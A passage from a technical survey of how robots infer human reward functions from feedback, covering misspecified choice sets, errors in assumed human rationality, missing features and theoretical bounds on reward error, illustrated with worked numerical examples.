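The person chooses c from the choice set C, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. A reward function can score a robot's trajectory but not a push or a sentence, so the grounding function ψ maps each option to a trajectory, or to several possible ones.

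| Feedback | Choice set | What each option translates into |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Off switch | Pressing it or leaving it alone | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on as planned |
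| Spoken instruction | Everything the person could have said | Any trajectory that fits the words |
| State of a room | Every state the person could have left it in | Any way of acting that would have produced that state |

The choice set determines what the robot can learn from a choice. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a goal without crossing a rug. If the person compares two trajectories that both end at the goal, the robot learns about the rug but nothing about the goal. If the person demonstrates the same trajectory, the robot also learns that the goal is good, because the person could have shown trajectories that didn't reach it.

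The choice set in a comparison is known because the robot displayed both options, but in a demonstration the robot has to assume one. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since a demonstrator can pick from far more options than anyone could list, but the robot's assumption about what those options were may be wrong.

### The shopper who saw one pack of peanuts

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied reward inference when the robot is wrong about which options the person had. In their example, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull pack with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. The robot assumes she compared both packs, so it concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

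An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose the shopper cares either about packaging, which makes the flashy pack worth 2 points more to her, or about value, which makes the dull pack worth 2 points more. The robot considers both equally likely, and assumes that β = 1 and that she sees both packs. Under these assumptions, she buys the flashy pack with probability 0.88 if she cares about packaging and 0.12 if she cares about value, so when she buys it, the robot's belief that she cares about packaging rises from 50% to 88%. But if she saw only the flashy pack, she would have bought it in either case, and the belief should have stayed at 50%.

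Repetition makes this worse. If she overlooks the dull pack every week, the robot's belief reaches 98% after two purchases and 99.995% after five.

The same mistake helps the robot if she does care about packaging. The robot then gives the truth a probability of 88%, when the evidence supports only 50%. So the harm depends on whether she would have made the same choice if she had seen everything the robot thinks she saw.

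### Harmless mistakes and harmful ones

Freedman and colleagues sorted these errors by how the set of options the robot assumed differs from the real one, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option across both sets. They left out cases where the person does something outside the set the robot assumed, because the robot can then detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe policy.

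The researchers tested each kind of error on four 20 × 20 grids with a goal in one corner and lava on some squares. The robot knew what the goal was worth, but not how the person felt about lava or each extra step. For each kind of error, they drew 24 random pairs of choice sets. A simulated person gave the best demonstration in the real set, and the robot interpreted it using the assumed set. Regret here is how much less true reward the robot earned than one that knew the real set, so a negative number means the error helped.

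| The robot's set, compared with the person's | Who had the best option | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some options | In both sets | 0.04 |
| Adds some options | In both sets | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | In both sets | −0.001 |
| Adds some options | Only in the robot's set | 0.228 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Only in the robot's set | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong set often made no difference to what the robot did. The average in the bottom row depends heavily on a few cases with very high regret. The worst of the 24 cases had a regret of 24.7 and accounts for half of that average, whereas no case in the two rows above exceeded 1.7.

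The figures in the first two rows are equal in size and opposite in sign, and Freedman and colleagues prove that they must be. Suppose the person would make the same choice from set X as from set Y. Let R(X) be the robot's reward if it assumes X, and R(Y) its reward if it assumes Y. If X is the real set, the regret from assuming Y is R(X) − R(Y). If Y is the real set, the regret from assuming X is R(Y) − R(X). These add up to zero, so the average regret is zero if both errors are equally common. The proof doesn't cover the shopper who cares about value, because she would have bought the dull pack if she had noticed it.

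Leaving options out tended to make the robot overconfident, and adding options tended to make it underconfident. The peanut example, where adding the dull pack made the robot overconfident, went the other way because the effect of an extra option depends on who would have wanted it. Suppose the shopper sees the dull pack and two equally flashy ones. A shopper who cares about packaging might just as well have bought the other flashy pack, so her purchase is weaker evidence, and the belief that she cares about packaging rises to 81% instead of 88%. A robot that leaves out the second flashy pack would still arrive at 88%, which is overconfident.

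### When the robot learns the opposite

The bottom row of the table includes cases in which the robot learned the reverse of what the person wanted. In one, the person could show only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The options the robot assumed the person had included that route but not the worse one, and all the others were shorter and had less lava. The person seemed to have picked the worst option, so the robot inferred that they wanted to walk a long way through lava.

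The peanuts can show why this is so much worse than just adding an option. A shopper likes fresh peanuts and loses a point for every week of age. The only packs left are two and three weeks old, and she buys the younger one. The robot wonders whether she gains or loses a point per week, and starts undecided with β = 1:

| Packs the robot thinks she could have bought | Belief that she likes fresh peanuts |
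|---|---|
| Two weeks old, three weeks old (correct) | 73% |
| Fresh, two weeks old, three weeks old | 31% |
| Fresh, two weeks old | 12% |

Wrongly believing that she could have chosen a fresh pack misleads the robot, but the three-week-old pack she turned down is still evidence of her true preference. If the robot also overlooks that pack, it has no evidence of that preference.

For this reason, Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a large choice set, which is more likely to include everything the person rejected. But their results only partly support this advice. The average loss was 0.228 for a set that was too large when the best option was out of the person's reach, and 0.04 for a set that only left options out. In the example with the old peanuts, a robot that thought the two-week-old pack was the only one on the shelf would have learned nothing and stayed at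 50%, which is better than 31%. A small set also makes it more likely that the person will do something the robot thought impossible, which would at least alert the robot to its error. The study excluded such cases. The advice is sound for a designer who cannot rule out the combination in the bottom row and has no better information about what the person could do.

A fifth grid shows how an ordinary human habit can make a large set harmful. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, since "goal" suggests an end point. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, so its set also included a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. That route was better, but the person hadn't considered it and gave a long demonstration through lava. The robot's set differed from the person's by this single route, and the regret was 0.666. In the other tests the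 choice sets were random, and all the people were simulated, so the study can't show how often real people's options produce each kind of error.

### Assuming too much reliability, or too little

Researchers often leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or use one fixed value for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found that overestimating β does much more damage than underestimating it.

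The peanut shopper can show why. Suppose she now sees both packs and one of them is worth 2 points more to her, but she shops in a hurry, with β = 0.5. She picks the pack she prefers 73% of the time. The robot again has to work out whether she cares about packaging or value, and its score is the log loss, which is 0.693 if it keeps its prior:

| β the robot assumes | Average log loss after one purchase |
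|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.652 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.582 |
| 1 | 0.665 |
| 5 | 2.69 |

Assuming a β five times too low does slightly less harm than assuming one twice too high. A robot that assumes too low a β learns slowly, but in this example it never does worse on average than if it had not observed the purchases. A robot that assumes too high a β can do worse, because it treats the 27% of purchases that were slips as deliberate.

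Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a person picks an option worth g less than the best one, that choice has probability at most exp(−βg) under the true reward function. With g = 2, this bound is 14% for β = 1 and 0.005% for β = 5, so a single mistake can almost rule out the true reward function.

They also claim that underestimating β is safe with a perfectly rational person, because the true reward function is then a maximum likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes. This is too strong. On the café grid, a person with β = 1 takes the detour more often if the puddle's penalty is 6 than if it is 2. So if a perfectly rational person with a penalty of 2 takes the detour, a robot that assumes β = 1 and uses maximum likelihood picks 6 over 2. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which differs between reward functions. However, the true reward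 function always ranks a rational person's choice first, so no value of β can make that choice look improbable.

An earlier study seems to contradict the finding that β matters. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modelled a person who gives a robot orders. The robot infers the person's reward function from the orders and then decides whether to follow them. A robot that used maximum likelihood took the same actions with the wrong β as with the right one, because β and the reward appear in the formula only as a product. If the robot's β is twice the true value, it infers rewards half as large, which leaves the best action unchanged.

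This works only if the robot can consider rewards of any size. A robot that averages over a posterior cannot compensate fully, because its prior gives some sizes more probability than others. Milli and colleagues found that such a robot was sensitive to β, and Ghosal and colleagues' robots also averaged over a posterior. The compensation also fails if the robot learns from two kinds of feedback with different values of β. Halving all the rewards can correct an error that affects both kinds equally, but not an error in how reliable one is compared with the other.

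### Fitting β for each kind of feedback

To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues gave people known reward functions and found the β that made their feedback most probable. If an experimenter knows that one pack of peanuts is worth 2 points more to a shopper than another, and the shopper picks it 73% of the time, the best fit is β = ln(0.73/0.27)/2 ≈ 0.5. In the experiments, the robot estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions. It then used five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward function to pick it out from 1,000 candidates.

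The simulated people moved around grids with coloured squares and gave feedback by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or stopping the robot partway along one. For all three types of feedback, a robot with a fitted β did almost as well as one that knew the true value. When people were very noisy, it clearly beat a robot that assumed β = 1.

Fitting β also helped when people had some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, though a robot with a correct model of the bias often did far better. Fitting β did not help with optimists, whose best-fitting β varied so much between reward functions that a value fitted on known rewards did not carry over to new ones.

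The shopper who notices only flashy packs is an extreme case of this. If an experimenter asks her to find the best value, she buys the flashy pack every time, and the best-fitting β is 0 (assuming it can't be negative). The robot then ignores her later purchases and its belief stays at 50%, which is correct. But if the experimenter asks her for the prettiest pack, she succeeds every time and the fitted β is very large. The robot then treats her next purchase as almost conclusive evidence that she loves packaging. Fitting β can therefore reduce the error caused by a wrong choice set or make it worse, depending on the calibration task.

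### Which question to ask

A robot that can choose between kinds of feedback also needs β to decide what to ask for. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations, in which the person picks from every possible trajectory instead of two, were more informative than comparisons only when people were reliable. When people were noisy, the robot learned more from comparisons, even if β was the same for both kinds of feedback.

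A small example shows how this happens. There are 100 routes, and the person wants one of four of them, which is worth 2 points. All the others are worth nothing. The robot knows the four candidates, and it can either ask for a demonstration or ask the person to choose between two of the four. The table gives the expected drop in its log loss, which starts at 1.39:

| β | After a demonstration | After a comparison |
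|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 0.35 |

A person with β = 5 almost always demonstrates the right route, so the robot can learn which route is right. A person with β = 0.5 demonstrates one of the 96 irrelevant routes 94% of the time, so the robot learns almost nothing. The comparison excludes those routes from the person's options. Several earlier methods start with demonstrations and then refine the reward with comparisons, which suits the person with β = 5 but not the one with β = 0.5.

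In one simulation, people were very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very reliable at comparisons (β = 10). The researchers gave the robot the correct values for choosing questions, interpreting answers, both, or neither. Using the correct values to choose questions made a large difference, because a robot that assumes β = 1 for everything undervalues comparisons and overvalues demonstrations. In another simulation, where β = 1 was too high for every kind of feedback, interpreting the answers correctly mattered more. The advice to err on the low side when estimating β therefore applies to interpreting answers. When choosing questions, a robot that underestimates β for one kind of feedback may fail to ask for the kind that would help it most.

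Seven people then gave the same kinds of feedback on a grid, with five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The experimenters made demonstrations hard by letting the controls slip. For each reward function, the robot used a β fitted on the other four. The fitted β worked better than β = 1 for demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, where people rarely made mistakes. The benefit was particularly large when the robot chose its own questions. The experiment confirms that a fitted β can help with real human noise, but it doesn't show how much it would help in ordinary use, because it had only seven participants and the researchers designed the interface to produce errors. It also relied on people adopting a reward function that someone else gave them.

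### One bad source among four

A robot that learns from several kinds of feedback might tolerate a wrong β for one of them. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, tested this with a method that infers a single reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. The method gives each kind of feedback its own likelihood and multiplies the likelihoods together, so nobody has to weight the feedback by hand.

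The researchers then made the simulated people much less reliable than the robot assumed. People compared trajectories with β = 0.01 while the robot assumed 5, and they gave demonstrations with β = 0.1 while the robot assumed 10. The robot also ignored noise in the ratings and misjudged how readily people would stop it. The scores below are averages over ten runs on two small grids, where 100 means the robot did as well as if it had known the true reward and 0 means it did no better than acting at random. With accurate models of all four kinds of feedback, the robot scored 100 on both grids.

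| Feedback the robot misjudged | Cliff grid: this feedback only | Cliff grid: all four kinds | Sparse grid: this feedback only | Sparse grid: all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 47 | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 15 | 38 | 10 | 50 |
| Ratings | 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Stops | 29 | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| All of them | | 43 | | 50 |

The other feedback made up almost completely for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for bad demonstrations, which alone did about as much damage as all four errors together. On a third grid, bad demonstrations were again the most harmful of the four, but the robot kept more of its score, which fell from 95 to 73.

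This is striking because the robot received only one demonstration on each grid, along with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. The person moved almost at random, but the robot interpreted every step as an expert's deliberate choice. Random errors probably partly cancel out across 64 comparisons, but there were no other demonstrations to offset the errors in this one. The robot would have done better to ignore the demonstration. With accurate models, every pair of feedback types scored at least 70 on both grids, including the pairs without demonstrations.

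Baur and colleagues describe demonstrations as the weak point of their method. The errors they tested were huge, with β wrong by a factor of 100 or 500, and their averages are imprecise, with standard errors of up to 17 points. They kept the robot's β fixed, though they note that their method could infer it along with the reward. If the robot had inferred β, it might have detected that the demonstration was inconsistent with all the other evidence.

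### When no reward explains the person

A person's behaviour can look unreliable to a robot because they care about something its reward function leaves out. Reward functions usually add up a list of features, such as distance from a laptop or the tilt of a cup, each multiplied by a weight. If the list omits something that matters to the person, no choice of weights will explain what they do.

Milli and colleagues studied a robot that decides for itself whether to follow orders. With an accurate model, it can do better than a robot that always obeys, because it can recognise a person's mistakes. If its list of features lacks one the person cares about, it treats sensible orders as mistakes and disobeys too often, and it may do worse than a robot that always obeys. Extra features that don't matter to the person make it more obedient, but it still does better than a robot that always obeys.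 Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

They also found a way for the robot to detect the problem. Suppose three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the two features the robot knows, and the person orders the middle one. Whatever weights the robot tries, one of the outer actions does at least as well, so it never has reason to prefer the middle one. But the person may have a good reason that involves a third feature. A robot that uses maximum likelihood should follow almost any first order, since some set of weights nearly always makes that order the best. If its calculations favor disobeying the first order, it is probably missing a feature and should obey.

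Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues used β itself as the warning sign, in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), and *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). When a person pushes a robot arm, the robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. It then estimates β from the difference in effort:

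β = k / (2λ · (‖actual push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²))

Here k and λ are constants. Suppose the person pushes with a strength of 2. If a push of 1.9 would have had the same effect on the robot's known features, the person was acting efficiently, and β is high. If a push of 0.5 would have been enough, β is about a tenth as large. In that second case, most of the person's effort went into something those features don't describe, such as moving the arm away from an object they leave out.

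The robot compares this estimate with values from training data, where the researchers knew whether the features could explain each push. This gives a probability that its features explain the new push. The robot then multiplies its usual change to the weights by that probability, so it learns little from a push that its features probably don't explain. This keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but Bobu and colleagues stress that it doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

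β may be low because the person cares about a missing feature or because they are just clumsy, and the robot can't tell which. This hardly matters if the robot only has to decide how much to learn, because it should be cautious in both cases. A more serious limit is that β comes out low only if no available reward function fits the person's choices. The peanut shopper buys the flashy pack every week, and a love of packaging explains this perfectly, so β is high and the robot gets no warning.

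Instead of learning less, the robot can try to find out what it is missing. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature its own β:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ)

The feature φᵢ might be the distance from a laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. Someone who carries a cup past the laptop at a different distance each time may not care about the laptop (θᵢ = 0), or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright (βᵢ = 0). The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, because only the product of θᵢ and βᵢ appears in the formula. It looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, comparing the variation with that of simulated people who were or weren't attending to them. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

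Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, they received no guidance, watched the robot carry out what it had learned so far, or heard which feature it was unsure about. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on average when people heard the feature, but got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after they watched the robot.

Most of this advantage came from the values of β. When the robot named the feature but then treated all demonstrations alike, the learned reward got worse by 0.017. When the researchers used the separate values of β in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Naming the feature is still useful because it supports the assumption that people were attending to it. People who had only watched the robot often misjudged which feature it had failed to learn. But the robot always named the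 right feature, so the study did not test what happens when it names the wrong one and then raises β for it.

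## How much reward error a given modelling error causes

The studies of choice sets and β each put one kind of error into the robot's model of the human and measured the damage. Because nobody will ever have a perfect model of a person, a designer also needs to know more generally whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward function.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a tiny error in the model of the human can make the inferred reward badly wrong. It also proves that, under a certain condition, the reward error is at most a fixed multiple of the modelling error.

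### Measuring the two errors

A human model predicts a policy for every reward function, so one can measure how wrong it is by comparing the predicted policy with the person's true one. Hong and colleagues do this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(true ‖ assumed) = Σ true(a) · log(true(a) / assumed(a))

The sum runs over the actions in one state. The divergence is 0 if the two policies agree and grows as the person more often takes actions to which the model gives low probability. On the grid with the café and the puddle, a person with β = 1 starts the dry detour 78% of the time, and a person with β = 5 does so 99.8% of the time. If the person has β = 1 and the robot assumes 5, the divergence is 0.87. If the person has β = 5 and the robot assumes 1, it is 0.23. The divergence is therefore larger when the robot overestimates the person's reliability than when it underestimates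 it, and overestimates also did more harm to reward inference in the experiments on β. The divergence becomes infinite if the person takes an action to which the model gives probability 0.

The paper combines the divergences into a single number for the whole task in two ways. The worst-case distance is the largest divergence across all states and reward functions. The weighted distance averages the divergence over states, weighting each state by how often the person visits it. Suppose the robot's model is perfect except on one square, where the divergence is 5, and the person spends a thousandth of their time there. The worst-case distance is then 5 and the weighted distance is 0.005.

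The reward function has parameters θ, such as the penalty for entering a puddle. The robot estimates θ by maximum likelihood, and the reward error is the squared distance between this estimate and the true θ.

### A tiny modelling error with a large effect

The first theorem shows that, however small the worst-case distance between the person and the human model, there are cases where the reward error is at least a quarter of the largest squared error possible. The proof uses a bandit, a task that ends after the person makes a single choice.

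An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A driver chooses between a main road and a slow scenic road, and θ, which runs from 0 to 1, is how much the driver cares about speed. Drivers with θ = 0 take the scenic road on 0.2% of trips, and this falls steadily to 0.1% for drivers with θ = 1. The robot's model is correct for every driver except those with θ = 1, for whom it predicts 0.3%. The worst-case distance between the model and the drivers' actual behaviour is about 0.0009.

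The robot now sees one trip, on the scenic road. Under the true policy, the best explanation is θ = 0, but under the robot's model it is θ = 1. The robot therefore concludes that a driver who doesn't care about speed cares about it as much as possible. Dividing all the percentages by ten makes the distance about ten times smaller but leaves the reward error unchanged.

Hong and colleagues consider such constructions adversarial and unrealistic, because someone has to place the bias exactly where it will point to the wrong reward. In the example's model, drivers take the scenic road less often as they care more about speed, then suddenly take it three times as often when they care most. The example also depends on very little data. A driver with θ = 0 takes the scenic road only once in 500 trips, and a robot that watched thousands of trips would correctly infer θ = 0.

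Schwarzer and colleagues cite Hong and colleagues' paper as evidence that reward inference can be highly brittle, which fits this theorem, but Hong and colleagues put more weight on the second theorem.

### A condition that limits the damage

The second theorem requires the robot's human model to be strongly log-concave. For any action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere, with a second derivative of −c or less for some positive number c.

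Such a curve has at most one peak. As a reward rises, people may choose an action more often and then less often, but never more often again. The drivers in the robot's model break this rule, because they give up the scenic road and then return to it.

If the condition holds, the reward error obeys this bound:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × weighted distance

The proof is short when the robot has plenty of data. Let L(θ) be the average log probability the model gives to the person's actions if their reward parameter is θ.

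1. The robot's estimate is the θ at which L is highest. Because L bends downwards by at least c, its value at a distance d from the peak is at least cd²/2 lower. The gap between L at the estimate and L at the true θ is therefore at least c/2 times the squared reward error.
2. No model can give the person's actions a higher average log probability than the person's own policy does. By the definition of KL divergence, L at the true θ falls short of this maximum by exactly the weighted distance. The gap in the first step can't be larger than this shortfall.
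3. So c/2 times the squared error is at most the weighted distance, and multiplying both sides by 2/c gives the bound.

The bound can be fairly tight. In one small example, a person with β = 1 repeatedly chooses between an option worth θ and one worth nothing, and the robot knows that θ is between 0 and 2. The true θ is 1, but the robot wrongly thinks that habit adds 0.1 to the first option's appeal, so it infers θ = 0.9, a squared error of 0.01. The weighted distance is 0.00097 and 2/c is about 21, so the theorem's upper bound on the squared error is about 0.02, about twice the actual error.

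The multiplier 2/c depends on how much the person's choices change when θ changes. In this example, c is β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the more popular option at the highest value of θ. If the person and the robot's model both had β = 5 instead of 1, the multiplier would rise from 21 to about 2,900, because the person would almost always pick the first option whether θ was 1.5 or 2. A very reliable person can therefore satisfy the condition and still leave the robot with a guarantee too weak to use. The same effect made rational people uninformative in Chan and colleagues' simulations.

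### People who turn back for good reasons

Dragan herself doubts that real people fully satisfy this condition. An appendix to the paper gives an example in which it fails, and it can also fail for someone who behaves sensibly.

Suppose a person comes to a fork in the road. The left branch leads to a shop that sells tea and coffee, and the right branch leads to a shop that sells only juice. Coffee is worth θ to the person, tea is worth 1 − θ, and juice is always worth 0.7. With β = 5, the person chooses as follows:

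| θ | Best drink on the left | Goes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tea, worth 1 | 82% |
| 0.5 | Either, worth 0.5 | 27% |
| 1 | Coffee, worth 1 | 82% |

As coffee becomes more attractive, the person stops choosing the left branch and then returns to it. Each drink's value changes steadily with θ, but the person's choice reverses because they plan ahead and value the left branch as much as the better of its two drinks.

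A robot that sees only the choice at the fork can't tell tea lovers (θ = 0) from coffee lovers (θ = 1), even with a perfect model. Suppose its model undervalues tea by 1%, so it predicts that tea lovers go left 81.0% of the time and coffee lovers 81.8%. Real tea lovers also go left 81.8% of the time, so with unlimited data the robot concludes that a tea lover has θ = 1. The worst-case distance is about 0.0002, but the reward error is as large as it can be. The reward error would be the same if the model undervalued tea by a millionth.

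Unlike the drivers on the scenic road, this person has no strange bias. Observing more visits to the fork wouldn't correct the robot's error, but watching a little longer would, because the robot would then see which drink the person buys. The theorem's condition therefore depends on which behaviour the robot observes as well as on how the person thinks.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition" and point out that Hong and colleagues explicitly leave open whether it should be expected to hold in typical circumstances. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, when usually many fit equally well. For example, adding one point to the value of every option doesn't change how a Boltzmann-rational person chooses.

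Their third objection is to measuring reward error by squared distance. Suppose a puddle is worth −0.01 to a person and the robot infers +0.01. The squared error is only 0.0004, but the robot will go out of its way to step in puddles. Conversely, if the robot infers rewards that are all ten times too large, the squared error may be enormous, but the best behaviour stays the same.

Milli and colleagues found that a wrong β can have this harmless effect for robots that use maximum likelihood. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the same rescaling, provided the rescaled weights are still among those the robot considers. It measures errors by how well the robot performs instead of by distance, and finds that, given enough data, the learned reward transfers to new tasks about as well as the demonstrator does. This result assumes that some reward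 close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour, so it would not help with the tea lover.

### False dynamics and short-sightedness

Two corollaries apply the second theorem to particular biases. If the robot is wrong about the person's internal dynamics, the reward error is at most a constant times the largest error in the transition probabilities. If it is wrong about how short-sighted the person is, the bound is proportional to the error in the discount factor.

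The constants are very large. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the first bound is 80,000 times the error in the transition probabilities, even before dividing by c. If θ is a number between 0 and 1, the squared error is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative unless the transition probabilities are accurate to within about one part in 80,000. An error of one percentage point, which would be very small for a model of a person's beliefs, gives a bound of 800.

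The bound is this large mostly because of the discount factor. At 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 in total, and a false belief can distort the person's plan at each of roughly the next 100 steps. Multiplying these gives 10,000. At 0.9 the product is 100, which would lower the bound to 800 times the error.

Long horizons cause the same difficulty when the robot misjudges how short-sighted the human is. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 100 to someone with a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 to someone with 0.98. A robot whose estimate of the discount factor is off by 0.01 can therefore misjudge how much the human values an action by up to 50, and it has to change the reward it infers to explain the difference.

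The corollaries guarantee that the reward error approaches zero as the model of the person's beliefs or foresight approaches the truth, as long as c stays fixed. They are less useful for estimating the size of the error. Because they bound the squared error, the bound on the distance between the inferred and true θ shrinks more slowly than the modelling error. To make this bound ten times smaller, a designer has to make the modelling error a hundred times smaller.

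*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a similar rate for a robot that learns from comparisons and can't see the whole state of the world, so it has to estimate the hidden part with an inexact model of the dynamics. The part of the reward error from its mistaken beliefs shrinks with the square root of the error in those beliefs. The proof also relies on a curve that bends strongly in one direction, so this requirement isn't limited to demonstrations.

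### Grids, a spacecraft and ten people

This bound is too loose to show how large reward errors are in practice, so Hong and colleagues also ran experiments. They used three grids, the game Lunar Lander with simulated biases, and a policy cloned from 10 people, meaning a model trained to imitate those people. They needed the clone because calculating how far the robot's model was from the truth requires knowing the human policy, and they had no other way to know it.

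The results supported the second theorem, since the inferred reward generally became more accurate as the assumed policy got closer to the true one. None of the settings produced the disastrous errors that the first theorem allows, which is evidence that such errors are not typical, at least on tasks like these.

The way the researchers improved the robot's models made this result more likely, however. They blended the wrong policy with the true one:

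assumed policy = (1 − λ) × wrong policy + λ × true policy

At λ = 0 the model has its full error, and at λ = 1 it is perfect. Increasing λ shrinks the error in every predicted probability by the same proportion. A real designer can't improve a model this way, because it requires knowing the true policy. Designers instead add something the model left out, such as hyperbolic discounting, which may correct one error while others remain.

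The rewards were also one-dimensional, meaning that a single number described what the person wanted. If the only unknown is the penalty for stepping in a puddle, a robot that sees a short-sighted person walk through one can only infer that the penalty is low. If the penalty for each step is also unknown, the robot may instead conclude that the person hates walking. With more unknowns, a modelling error can distort the reward in more ways, and several reward functions are more likely to fit the behaviour equally well. The study ruled out such ties by assuming that behaviour identifies the true reward.

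The clone adds some uncertainty, because it may miss habits that did not show clearly in ten people's play. It also represents people as following a fixed policy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) criticises several earlier studies of human error for assuming that people's policies never change. Someone who is still improving at a task has no single true policy for the robot's model to approach.

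### Why a wrong model can still be worse than none

Chan and colleagues found that a robot with the wrong model of a biased person can do worse than one that ignores the person and keeps its prior. This is consistent with a theorem that limits the reward error from a wrong model, because the limit is high when the modelling error is large and involves no comparison with the prior.

The puddle shows how large the modelling error can be. As before, the person plans only three steps ahead and walks through the puddle whether it costs 0 or 3 points, which the robot considers equally likely. The robot assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational and notices the dry route:

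| β the robot assumes | KL divergence when the cost is 3 | Average log loss | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.696 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 0.91 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 6.45 | 4.5 |
| Robot ignores the behaviour | | 0.693 | 2.25 |

The first three squared errors are for a robot that uses maximum likelihood. It always infers a cost of 0, which is right half the time and has a squared error of 9 otherwise. The robot in the bottom row guesses 1.5, halfway between the two possibilities, and does better by both measures.

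Chan and colleagues used β = 10. At that value, the divergence in the habit example is 12.9, more than ten thousand times the weighted distance. They studied biases at full strength under a badly wrong model, while Hong and colleagues studied what happens as a model becomes nearly right.

The two studies also measured different things. Chan and colleagues scored their robot by log loss, which penalizes confidence in a false answer, but Hong and colleagues' robot made a single estimate, so its confidence didn't affect its score. In the table, raising the assumed β from 0.1 to 10 makes the log loss about nine times larger but doesn't change the squared error. Log loss matters to a designer whose robot acts cautiously when it is unsure, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it.

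Chan and colleagues' other finding, that a roughly right model often does much better than the Boltzmann model, agrees better with the theorem.

### When a better model gives a worse reward

Milli and Dragan proved that one human model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring rewards. Hong and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly to the example in that proof, because the theorem assumes log-concavity. The example has only two reward functions, with none between them, so log-concavity isn't defined.

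The two results also assume different amounts of data. Milli and Dragan's robot inferred a reward from each behaviour separately, starting from a prior that didn't match the people it was watching. If it had seen many choices by the same person, it would have inferred the right reward with either model, because each reward function eventually produces a behaviour that the other never does.

Even with more data and log-concavity, a better predictor may not infer better rewards, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, and that bound can fall while the error rises. Suppose a person chooses between fruit and chocolate every morning and every evening. The reward parameter θ is how much more they like fruit than chocolate. They like both equally, so θ = 0. In the morning the fruit is at eye level, which makes it seem 1 point better than it is. In the evening the chocolate is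 at eye level and seems 1 point better instead. With β = 1, the person picks fruit on 73% of mornings and 27% of evenings.

One model ignores where the food is placed. A better one accounts for the placement in the morning but not in the evening:

| Robot's model | Weighted distance | Largest squared error the theorem allows | Inferred θ | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores placement | 0.111 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
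| Corrects for the morning only | 0.055 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

Both models satisfy the theorem's condition (the table uses c = 0.105, which is valid for both if θ is between −1 and 1). The first model gives the right answer because its two errors cancel. The second model has only one of these errors, so its weighted distance is half as large, but the remaining error makes the robot infer that the person prefers chocolate.

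A model that also corrected for the evening would be perfect, and the robot would again infer θ = 0. Blending the first model towards the true policy, as in Hong and colleagues' experiments, would not have revealed the problem, because it would have reduced both errors equally and kept the inferred θ at 0.

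## What kinds of error inference can tolerate: the theory of Skalse and Abate

Hong and colleagues' bound on the reward error requires a single best-fitting reward function, but many usually fit equally well, even if the robot has a perfect model of the human and unlimited data. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) dropped this requirement and worked out exactly which modelling errors a robot can tolerate.

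### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose a person moves between a kitchen and a garden. At each step they choose which room to be in next, and their discount factor is 0.9. Here are three reward functions they might have:

| Step | Plain | Arrival | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to garden | 1 | 10 | 181 |
| Stay in the garden | 1 | 0 | −19 |
| Garden to kitchen | 0 | −10 | −200 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

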